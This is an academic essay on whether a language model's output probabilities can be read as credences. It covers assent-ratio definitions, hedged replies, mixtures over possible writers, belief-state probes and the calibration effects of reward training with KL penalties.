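Hofweber and colleagues defend a version of the normalised principle that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They put the question in a standard form, "Is it the case that $p$?" Call this question $q$, and let $A$ be the set of all replies that assent and $D$ the set of all that dissent. Then

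$$as(p) = \sum_{r \in A} P(r \mid q)$$

$$ds(p) = \sum_{r \in D} P(r \mid q)$$

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

The replies can be whole phrases, such as "I couldn't agree more", and there is no limit to how many there are. Adding up their probabilities can also count some replies twice, because the probability that a reply opens with "Yes" already includes the probability of "Yes, indeed".

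Hofweber and colleagues suggest that comparing "Yes" with "No" may be enough in practice. If "No" accounts for 0.12 of the 0.15 for denials in the example, this shortcut gives 0.55/0.67, or 0.82, which is close to the full figure. It would be less accurate for a model that usually disagreed in some other way, such as with "Actually, ...". It also counts "Yes, probably" as plain assent, because it uses only the first word.

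They divide by the total probability of assent and dissent because a model may give replies unrelated to what it believes, such as saying that as an AI it can't discuss the matter. Dividing excludes these replies, however common they are. If affirmations had a probability of 0.0065 and denials 0.0015, the credence would again be 0.81, although it would be based on less than 1% of the total probability. That is a weak basis for a credence, especially if the model declines to answer more often when it is unsure.

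The definition doesn't require credences in a claim and its denial to sum to 1. To find the model's credence that Fincher did *not* direct Fight Club, the experimenter has to ask a separate question, and the result might be 0.40 when coherence requires 0.19. Hofweber and colleagues would treat this as a failure of rationality in the model, not a fault in the definition. That seems right, since people's credences can be incoherent too. Because the definition doesn't guarantee coherence, experimenters can test for it. But the shares for assent and dissent within a single question sum to 1 only because the experimenter has divided them by their total, so that sum is no evidence that the model is coherent.

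The formula captures only *revealed* belief, so it would give a credence near 0 to a model that was certain Fincher directed the film but set on denying it. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that we can make sense of such a case, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and it isn't clear what a model's belief would be apart from the text it produces. Anyone who thinks beliefs are internal states will find the case easier to imagine and will want a measure that doesn't depend on honest answers.

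### Hedged answers

Keeling and Street reject the normalised principle because of replies like "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure", which express attitudes towards the claim without affirming or denying it. The principle includes "yes" and "no" and excludes "triangle" because of their meanings, so it can't consistently ignore the meaning of "probably".

It is also unclear how to include hedged replies such as "probably". Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%. The percentages measure how likely the model is to produce each word, whereas "probably" expresses a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two into one number.

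Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out when determining a model's credence, so that they can then ask whether its hedges suit that credence, for example whether "I am certain" goes with a credence close to 1. If the hedges helped to determine the credence, the comparison would be partly circular. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that $p$" as "$p$, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half as assent.

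This is a reasonable answer for phrases in which the model describes its own state of mind. It works less well for "Probably". Someone who replies "Probably" hasn't asserted that Fincher directed the film, so her reply contains no plain assent to separate from the comment. She also seems to be talking about Fincher, not about herself.

There is at least one way to put the two scales together. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes a bridge with two stages. The experimenter first chains the token probabilities into a distribution over complete phrases, then uses a semantic map to get from phrases to states of the world. For yes-or-no questions, a crude map of this sort could assign each reply $r$ the degree of confidence $v(r)$ that it expresses, and average over the set $R$ of all the replies that express one:

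$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{r \in R} P(r)\,v(r)}{\sum_{r \in R} P(r)}$$

If affirmations count as 1, denials as 0 and every hedge as 0.7, the credence in the worked case is (0.65 + 0.084)/0.92, or 0.80. If all the hedges were "unlikely", with a value of 0.2, it would be 0.73. Whatever values the hedges were given, it would stay between 0.71 and 0.84, so with this little hedging the normalised figure of 0.81 can't be far from the average.

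The two rules give different credences when a model mostly hedges. Suppose it gives "Probably" a probability of 0.98, "Yes" 0.018 and "No" 0.002. The Minimal Assent Connection leaves out "Probably" and yields a credence of 0.90. The average is 0.70, which is a much more natural description of a model that nearly always says "Probably".

However, averaging gives a credence of 0.7 both to a model that always says "Probably" and to one that says "Yes" in 70% of runs and "No" in the other 30%. The first model consistently expresses moderate confidence, while the second contradicts itself from one run to the next. This is a serious fault, because nothing in the formula justifies treating the two as equally confident. So Keeling and Street are right that arithmetic alone can't connect the two scales, even though their objection makes little numerical difference when hedges are rare.

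The same gap exists for a model that never hedges. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the more confident a model is in a claim, the more likely it is to say "yes", other things being equal. This supports using the ratio to rank claims, but it doesn't show that the ratio equals the credence. A model could have a ratio of 0.81 when its credence is 0.7, and 0.99 when its credence is 0.9. It would be more likely to say "yes" when it is more confident, as they argue, but their definition would give the wrong credence both times.

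They could reply that a language model has no other credence that the ratio could fail to match. But they also say that a stronger belief is one that is harder to give up in the face of new evidence or a conflicting belief. An experimenter could test whether the ratio tracks this by giving a model evidence against several claims and recording which answers change. If the model gave up claims with high ratios more easily than claims with low ones, the ratio would not be measuring strength of belief in their sense.

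### What the question measures

Hofweber and colleagues are wary of instructing a model to answer only "yes" or "no", because the instruction changes the text that the model is continuing. The question itself also changes that text. The model computes no probability for what follows "Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club?" until an experimenter types the question. A base model then predicts how a text containing that question would continue, and the prediction depends on where such questions tend to appear. "Is it true that Einstein failed mathematics?" probably appears mostly on pages that correct the story, so the phrasing alone would make "No" more likely. Keeling and Street add that different phrasings of one question can yield different probabilities.

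Wiegreffe and colleagues separated the effects of two parts of a prompt, the question and the list of possible answers. They tested six models, all from 2023 or earlier, on multiple-choice exam questions with four options. With neither part in the prompt, the models gave the four options almost no probability in total. Showing the list alone raised the total to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, about chance. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more percentage points but improved accuracy by 12. The list thus led the models to put probability on the listed options, while the question changed how they divided it among them.

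This is a good reason to prefer the normalised principle to the additive one. The total probability of "yes" and "no" seems to depend largely on whether the model has picked up the format, which has nothing to do with Fincher. But dividing by the total doesn't remove every effect of the prompt. Two of the base models, OPT 30B and a version of GPT-3 called curie, were most accurate when the prompt did not list the options. If the list had affected only the total, the ranking of the options, and therefore the accuracy, would have stayed the same.

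Asking a question can also test the wrong ability. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that has learned the grammar of English from text in which the word "grammatical" never occurs. It couldn't answer "Is this sentence grammatical?" despite having the relevant knowledge. They therefore prefer to compare the string probabilities of two sentences that convey nearly the same message, one of which has a grammatical error. This kind of test isn't available for truth, because a true sentence and a false one always convey different messages, and the false one may well have the higher probability if more people write it. Anyone who wants to learn about a model's credences from its output probabilities therefore has little choice but to ask it questions.

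An answer can be evidence of belief even when we have to ask for it. If someone has never considered whether Fincher directed Fight Club until we ask her, we still take her reply as evidence of what she thinks, because we expect the same opinion to show up elsewhere, for example when she recommends his films to a friend or corrects someone who credits Tarantino. If a model's probability of "Yes" rose and fell with its probability of including Fight Club in a list of Fincher's films and of correcting a user who named the wrong director, that would be some evidence of a single underlying credence. If the probability of "Yes" varied independently of everything else the model did, it would be better to regard it as a forecast of what someone would reply to that question, which for a base model depends on who is likely to be replying.

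## Base-model predictions as mixtures over possible writers

Base models learn to predict the writing of millions of people, many of whom disagree. After the question "Is the Earth flat or round?", the best prediction depends on who is likely to be answering. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model infers the traits of a text's writer, including their beliefs, and uses them to predict the next words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a similar account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, and credit part of it to a writer known as Janus. They call the model, together with the program that samples from it, a simulator, and the characters whose words it produces simulacra.

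### The sum over writers

Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ a possible answer, and $i$ a type of writer. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, i)$$

The first factor, the weight of a type, is the probability that a writer of that type wrote the text. The second is the probability that such a writer would give the answer. Suppose 90% of the likely writers answer "round" with probability 0.99, and the other 10% believe the Earth is flat and answer "round" with probability 0.05. The model's probability for "round" is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.90.

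The 0.90 figure in this example mostly reflects how common the two groups are. Nobody in either group has to be 90% confident that the Earth is round, because the first group may be certain that it is and the second certain that it is flat. The evidence doesn't support a credence of 0.90 either, since it puts the Earth's roundness beyond reasonable doubt.

Even when every writer is reasonable, the share who give an answer can also be a poor guide to how strongly the evidence supports it. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) discusses independent judges who are each more likely than not to be right. If 101 such judges each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that reproduced the judges' answers in proportion would still give the correct answer a probability of only about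 0.6. Where people share a misconception, the model gives the false answer too high a probability because so many people repeat it.

The weights change as the text goes on, according to Bayes' theorem:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{P(i)\,P(x \mid i)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(x \mid j)}$$

Suppose the question comes after the sentence "NASA faked the photographs", which appears in 20% of texts by flat-Earth believers and 0.1% of texts by everyone else. The weight on everyone else falls from 0.9 to 0.04, and the probability of "round" falls from 0.90 to 0.09. The probability falls because the sentence is strong evidence about who is writing, even though it is hardly evidence about the shape of the planet.

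The model's own output has the same effect. In about one run in ten, the program samples "flat", which then becomes part of the input. The weight of the flat-Earth believers rises to 0.91, and if the same question comes up again, the probability of "round" is only 0.13. A person who picked an answer at random wouldn't become more confident in it just by saying it aloud.

### Do networks infer the writer?

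The sum holds mathematically for any way of dividing writers into types, so it must be true of an ideal predictor of text. Whether real networks keep track of who is writing is an empirical question.

Andreas tested this with an invented encyclopedia. One type of author believed a set of propositions, A, another believed a different set, B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article was unlabeled and listed ten propositions that its author believed. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles. A linear probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average hidden state for type A, it produced type A propositions 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to represent the author's type, and the representation influenced its output.

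Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a language model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition when its training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs. On his view, only the individual writers it models have beliefs. The encyclopedia example is a rather favourable case for this conclusion, however, because it includes no facts for the authors to observe, so the network can learn only about the authors. In real text, people often agree because they have seen the same thing.

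Larger models also answer differently depending on who seems to be writing. Andreas describes an experiment by Stephanie Lin and colleagues with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and dropped below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these two changes to the prompt gave any information about the questions. The models date from 2022 or earlier, but the experiment shows how much an answer can depend on the implied writer while the model's parameters stay fixed.

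Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. The chatbot never settled on an object, though they note that it could do so by writing one down in a hidden monologue. They conclude that it doesn't settle on a character either, and that the simulator has no beliefs of its own.

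### Completions, best responses and events

Wagner and Abend distinguish three probability distributions that researchers often confuse. They use a biased coin to show how all three differ. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads in 80% of cases.

| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | How people continue a sentence about the toss | 0.8 |
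| Best responses | What to answer in order to be right as often as possible | 1 |
| Events | How the coin lands | 0.6 |

The best response is always "heads", which does not show the uncertainty about the toss. A base model estimates the distribution of completions, but a question in the prompt can make the other two distributions relevant, because people who write answers to questions are often trying to be right.

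If the text establishes that the writer saw how the coin landed, she always reports the outcome faithfully, and each outcome can be worded in only one way, then the probability that she writes "heads" equals the probability that the coin lands heads. Wagner and Abend point out that this fails if she lies, sees badly or thinks the outcome too obvious to mention.

Bananas are a case of the last kind. Wagner and Abend cite work by Paik and colleagues from 2021, who found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom bother to write that a banana is yellow. This is called reporting bias. If $P_E(y)$ is the probability of an outcome and $r(y)$ is the share of cases in which writers mention it, then among the reports that people do write

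$$P(\text{report says } y) = \frac{P_E(y)\,r(y)}{\sum_{y'} P_E(y')\,r(y')}$$

If 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% green, and writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 50% of the green ones, then about 74% of the reported colours are green. If writers mentioned both colours at the same rate $r$, that rate would cancel out and the reported proportions would match the true ones, even if most bananas went unreported. The distortion comes from writers leaving out some outcomes more often than others.

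A model that gives "green" a probability of 0.74 here is predicting text accurately, and it may also contain enough information to answer correctly when asked what colour most bananas are. For this reason, Wagner and Abend criticise studies that treat the probability of generating an answer as the model's confidence that the answer is correct.

### Credences about the text

A defender of credences in base models can accept all of this and reply that the mixture weights are themselves credences. In the example about the Earth, the model assigns 0.1 to the proposition that the writer believes the Earth is flat and 0.90 to the proposition that the next word is "round", and each proposition is true or false. On this reply, 0.90 is a credence, but in a different proposition from the one the experimenter asked about.

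The reply fits a common explanation of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from its prompt without a change to its parameters. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the model in effect performs Bayesian inference about which process generated the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) follows this approach and treats a model's output as resulting from inference over "latent concepts" learned in training. This inference has the same structure as the sum over writers, with concepts in place of types of writer.

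But a system can behave as if it were weighing hypotheses without containing anything that corresponds to the weights. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights themselves in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. The residual stream is the running series of hidden states that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes from layer to layer. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens should have a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, then after token $x$ it should become

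$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each position a probability of 1/3. If she sees a 1, it is either the fixed 1, which had a probability of 1/3, or a random digit that came out as 1, which had a probability of 1/6. So she is two-thirds confident that a random digit comes next and one-third confident that the fixed 0 does. If she then sees a 0, it is equally likely to be the random digit or the fixed 0. If she had instead seen 0 and then 1, she would know her position exactly.

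| Digits seen | Belief state | Next digit is 1 | The digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Half "fixed 0 is next", half "fixed 1 is next" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | Certain that the random digit is next | 0.5 | 0 |

The two readers have different belief states because one is uncertain about where she is, while the other knows where she is and faces a random event. Both would give the same probabilities for the next digit, so we can't distinguish the two conditions from those token probabilities alone.

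Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the networks' internal activations. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the network. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. In another process, many different belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. For this process, the distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched the differences in next-token predictions (0.31), so the network kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used these representations to update its predictions.

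In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary language models, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Probes recovered the belief states well, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then altered the part of the language models' hidden states that the probes had picked out. Inserting an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, while the main interventions on the same part left the predictions about as good as usual. This is some evidence that the language models use the information, which is a condition for representing it.

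However, the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well. The models also needed thousands of letters before their predictions settled. Even then, the main model's output was typically no more accurate than a rule based on the last three to five letters. In most cases, a simple readout from the hidden layers predicted the sequence better than the model's output did, so the hidden states contained predictive information that the output probabilities did not reflect.

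Ordinary prose is much harder to test, because nobody knows its hidden variables. Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by having one language model write text while he pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions, switching between neighbouring directions at random. He then trained a small transformer on the text. A probe on the new network identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer, and matched the ideal observer's belief state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network trained on text where the variable could jump to any of the eight directions reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore seems to come from recognising the current direction, and only a little from learning how the variable moves. Whether models have belief states for the natural variables of language,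 such as the kind of discourse a text belongs to, is still an open question according to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

These experiments weaken the claim that a simulator has no beliefs of its own. The states they found come in degrees, change with the evidence and, at least in the letter sequences, influence the model's predictions. Those are the main features a mentalist requires of a credence. The objection that a base model's states aim at prediction rather than truth is also weaker here, because predicting well and being right are the same thing when the proposition is about which token comes next.

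### From the text to the world

Credences about a text can include credences about what it describes. Andreas reports a 2021 study in which Li and colleagues trained probes to read the condition of objects from a model's hidden states as it processed text adventures and laboratory instructions. The probes were up to 97% accurate, even for facts that the text only implied, and could distinguish what was not yet settled from what was known to be false. When the researchers edited the model's representation of a beaker so that the beaker was empty, the model stopped generating instructions to pour it out. But the beaker exists only in the text, and a model could track one equally well in a novel, so this result doesn't show that the model has credences about the actual world.

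To see how it might have them, we can add the state of the world, $s$, to the sum. If the type of writer and the state of the world are independent given the text, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x) \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, i, s)$$

The new factor $P(s \mid x)$ is a credence about the world. Including it can improve predictions wherever the facts affect what people write, because those facts explain why people who have never met give the same answer.

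The same output probability can therefore come from uncertainty about the writer or uncertainty about the world, and the model's prediction for a second writer can help to distinguish them. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Jones beat Patel in a village election, and reporters get such results right 999 times in 1,000. Its probability that a local reporter will name Jones as the winner is then about 0.90. If one reporter writes "Patel", the probability that a second, independent reporter will write "Jones" should fall to about 0.01. In the earlier example, the probability that someone will write that the Earth is round is also 0.90. If one writer answers "flat", the probability that a second writer, chosen independently from the same population, will answer "round" should stay at 0.90, because the first answer is evidence only about the person who gave it.

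An experimenter would have to make clear in the prompt that the two writers are independent, because flat-Earth believers often appear on the same web pages. The direction and rough size of a change in probability would also be more informative than its exact value. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested language models on a range of inference problems and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. Like other kinds of incoherence, this doesn't rule out that the models have credences.

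Even if a base model has such credences, the probability it assigns to an answer can be far from them. In the expanded sum, a model could assign probability 1 to the Earth being round but only 0.90 to the answer "round", because one writer in ten would deny that it is round.

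## What output probabilities mean after reinforcement learning

A base model's probability for an answer is a prediction of what comes next in a text. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples outputs from the model, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the network's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. The resulting probabilities still sum to 1, but they now describe how often the model will produce each output as an action. Similarly, the probability that a chess player will open with her king's pawn may be close to 1 even if she expects to lose half her games.

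### The reward objective

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, distinguish a generative model, which should capture the variety in a body of text, from a policy, which should choose the best action. If training maximises only expected reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several outputs if they tie. This is true even when the reward perfectly measures what people want. When correct outputs receive a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, a policy that divides its probability among several correct outputs is as good as one that always gives the same correct output. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the result in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they write that any optimal policy for this reward puts all its probability on a single correct output.

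To preserve some of the original variety, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability for output $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new policy's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how much the penalty counts. The policy that maximises $J$ is

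$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the question is who directed a little-known film, and the starting model gives "Keller" a probability of 0.6 and "Moreau" 0.4. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Only one of the two men directed the film, so on this question each answer would always earn the same reward. But suppose the network can't tell this question apart from many others, and its leading answer is right on 60% of them and its other answer on 40%. Training can then respond only to the averages, which are expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds for Keller are

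$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = 1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11.1$$

so the policy gives "Keller" a probability of about 0.92. The result depends heavily on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Policy's probability of "Keller" | Chance that "Keller" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | Over 0.9999 | 0.6 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy scores 0.558 on the objective. Keeping the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.520. Always answering "Keller" would increase both the reward and the penalty, and would score 0.549.

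The formula also covers models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the formula applies to the total probability of all outputs that end in a given answer, which is what sampling agreement estimates.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. This doesn't show that 0.92 is an updated credence, because the "evidence" is the assumption that the output earns a high reward, and the developer decides how strong it is by choosing $\beta$. In the worked case, the update also counts the same information twice. The starting model favours "Keller" because such answers are right 60% of the time, and the reward then favours "Keller" for the same reason, so the update adds no new information about the film.

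### Giving the best answer every time

As the coin example in the last section showed, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should always give her best answer, however unsure she is. Wagner and Abend apply this to how researchers measure confidence. Suppose one model answers "When was Mark Bils born?" with "March 22, 1958", while another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If accuracy is the aim, both should give that date every time unless another date is more likely. The probability of generating the date would then be close to 1 for both, and only the hedge would reflect the difference in confidence.

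The example comes from a 2024 study by Yona and colleagues, who compared how decisively models word their answers with how likely the models are to generate those answers. They found large gaps and concluded that models convey their uncertainty poorly. Wagner and Abend reply that the gaps are unsurprising, because generation probability was never a measure of confidence. They make the same criticism of a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which compared output probabilities with probe readings. They also object to a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that calibrated models must produce false statements at a certain rate, because the proof assumes that calibration is a suitable aim for generated answers.

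Wagner and Abend are right that such a gap does not prove a defect, but their argument describes an ideal answerer, and real models often fall short of it. If a model gives three different birth dates for the same person in three runs, all without hedging, at least two are false. That is a good reason to say the model conveys its uncertainty badly, whatever its generation probabilities measure.

Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models five sample questions with answers, followed by a new question, and found that the models' sampling agreement closely matched their accuracy. One likely explanation is that the prompt resembles a quiz with an answer key, whose writer reports answers she already knows, like the faithful witness to the coin toss. A question alone therefore doesn't make a base model always give its best guess, although Wagner and Abend think it can.

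### Rewards for guessing

Many rewards also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues consider tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing false claims.

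Benchmarks affect a model's behaviour only if developers train models to do well on them, but training on checkable answers builds the same scoring into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual reward for correctness is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for an admission of ignorance as for a mistake.

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Reward training can produce such varied answers, even though it is expected to make a model settle on one. If a model has no idea when someone was born, every date has about the same expected reward, so the exponential factors in the formula cancel out. The optimal policy then keeps the starting model's proportions among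 the dates, while any reward for answering makes "I don't know" less likely. The varied answers could also mean that the training never covered such questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

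$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $p = 0.8$, it is worth answering at a threshold of 0.75, where the expected score is 0.2, but not at 0.9, where it is −1. Under this scheme, the best action depends on how likely the answer is to be right, as well as on which answer is most likely.

### Calibration before and after reward training

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning changes calibration is a set of plots OpenAI published in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots show the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, these probabilities closely matched how often those options were correct, but the match was clearly worse afterwards.

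In an apparent counterexample, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96 on medical exam questions, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. But this compares two different models, so it can't show what reward training did to either. The effect is also hard to see at high probabilities. If a model's best answer has a 93% chance of being right, a policy that nearly always gives that answer will look almost calibrated. The gap between the policy's probability and its accuracy is much larger when the chance is 60%.

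Nakkiran and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2025, running more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used trivia and mathematics questions and measured agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

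A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B helps to separate the effects of reward-based methods from those of other further training. The versions were the base model, one fine-tuned on sample responses, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Since the fine-tuned version kept the log loss used in pretraining, this is some evidence that changing the objective matters more for calibration than changing from plain text to questions and answers.

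Their explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different changes. Suppose a base model gives its top answers 70% probability on a set of questions, but only 60% of them are right. It could lower its log loss by moving some probability away from those answers, and training should make such a simple improvement. When training rewards correct answers instead, the same change would lower the expected score, because the top answers are still the most likely to be right.

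Reasoning can also disturb calibration in models that have had no reward training. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step on school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others, so the models were underconfident. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, and overconfident on harder ones. Reward training evidently doesn't make every model put all its probability on a single answer.

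Damani and colleagues measured a different signal, the average probability of the tokens in a model's final answer. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers and no KL penalty. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, but the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant information for two-thirds of the questions, so a well-calibrated model should have been unsure much of the time. The trained model answered 63% of the questions correctly, and its average token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36. The error would have been 0.37 if every probability had been 1, so the model was almost as overconfident as it could be at that accuracy.

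The reward may not be the only reason. Damani and colleagues note that the model usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, which made the tokens of the final answer easy to predict. Suppose the reasoning ends in "Keller" in six of ten runs and in "Moreau" in the other four. The final answer's tokens could still have a probability of 0.99 in every run, because a token probability read after the reasoning measures how reliably the model repeats the conclusion it has already reached.

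Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way and tested it on problems from a mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. A full solution to such a problem runs to many tokens, so its string probability would be tiny. These figures must therefore come from some other signal, which makes them weaker evidence about output probabilities than the results of Damani and colleagues.

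*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) still describes models trained on rewards for correctness as systematically overconfident, and argues that calibration has to be trained separately.

### What remains of the starting distribution

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still carry information about confidence. Suppose the starting model is calibrated, each question has two possible answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives the following probabilities.

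| Chance that the leading answer is right | Policy's probability for it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.917 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 |
| 0.8 | 0.9994 |
| 0.9 | 0.99996 |

The policy's probabilities are far too high, but they are in the right order. An experimenter with enough labelled questions could use a table like this to convert 0.917 back to 0.6.

The experiment by Damani and colleagues is consistent with this. Their model's answer probabilities were badly calibrated, but right answers had higher probabilities than wrong ones in 72% of comparisons. A linear probe trained on the same model's hidden states ranked the right answer higher only 55% of the time, and a separate language model trained to predict the first model's errors did so 66% of the time. The ranking by probability may still not come from a credence, because answers with unusual names or several possible spellings have less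 predictable tokens and may also be wrong more often.

Because this model had no KL penalty, the penalty can't explain why the information survived. Incomplete training might. In the simplest case, where training adjusts a single number that controls the probability $p$ of one of two answers, the expected reward rises with that number at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr)$$

where $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the expected rewards of the two answers. Training therefore separates closely matched answers slowly. If it stops early, those answers will have less extreme probabilities than answers with a clear lead, and some of the order will remain. With enough further training, every leading answer would approach a probability of 1 and the differences would become too small to measure by sampling.

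### Recovering a credence from the policy

If training has reached the optimum of the penalised objective, we can solve the formula for the difference in expected reward between two answers:

$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} - \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]$$

For Keller and Moreau, the policy's odds are 11.1 and the starting odds are 1.5. Their logarithms are about 2.4 and 0.4, so the difference in expected reward is $0.1 \times 2.0$, or 0.2. Exactly one of the answers is right, so the two expected rewards add up to 1 and must be 0.6 and 0.4.

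This calculation requires knowing the starting model's probabilities and the value of $\beta$, and knowing that training came close to the optimum. Someone who used $\beta = 0.2$ would get 0.7 for Keller instead of 0.6. The policy alone isn't enough, because different combinations of starting probability and expected reward can produce the same policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy probability of 0.97 could come from a starting probability of 0.8 and an expected reward of 0.6, or from a starting probability of 0.6 and an expected reward of 0.65. If training had no KL penalty, as in the experiment by Damani and colleagues, there is no $\beta$ to use.

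We would also need to know what the reward measured. If human raters liked the style of the "Moreau" answer enough to add 0.2 to its reward, the two answers would earn equal rewards and the policy would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. An experimenter who assumed the reward measured only correctness would infer that each man was equally likely to have directed the film.

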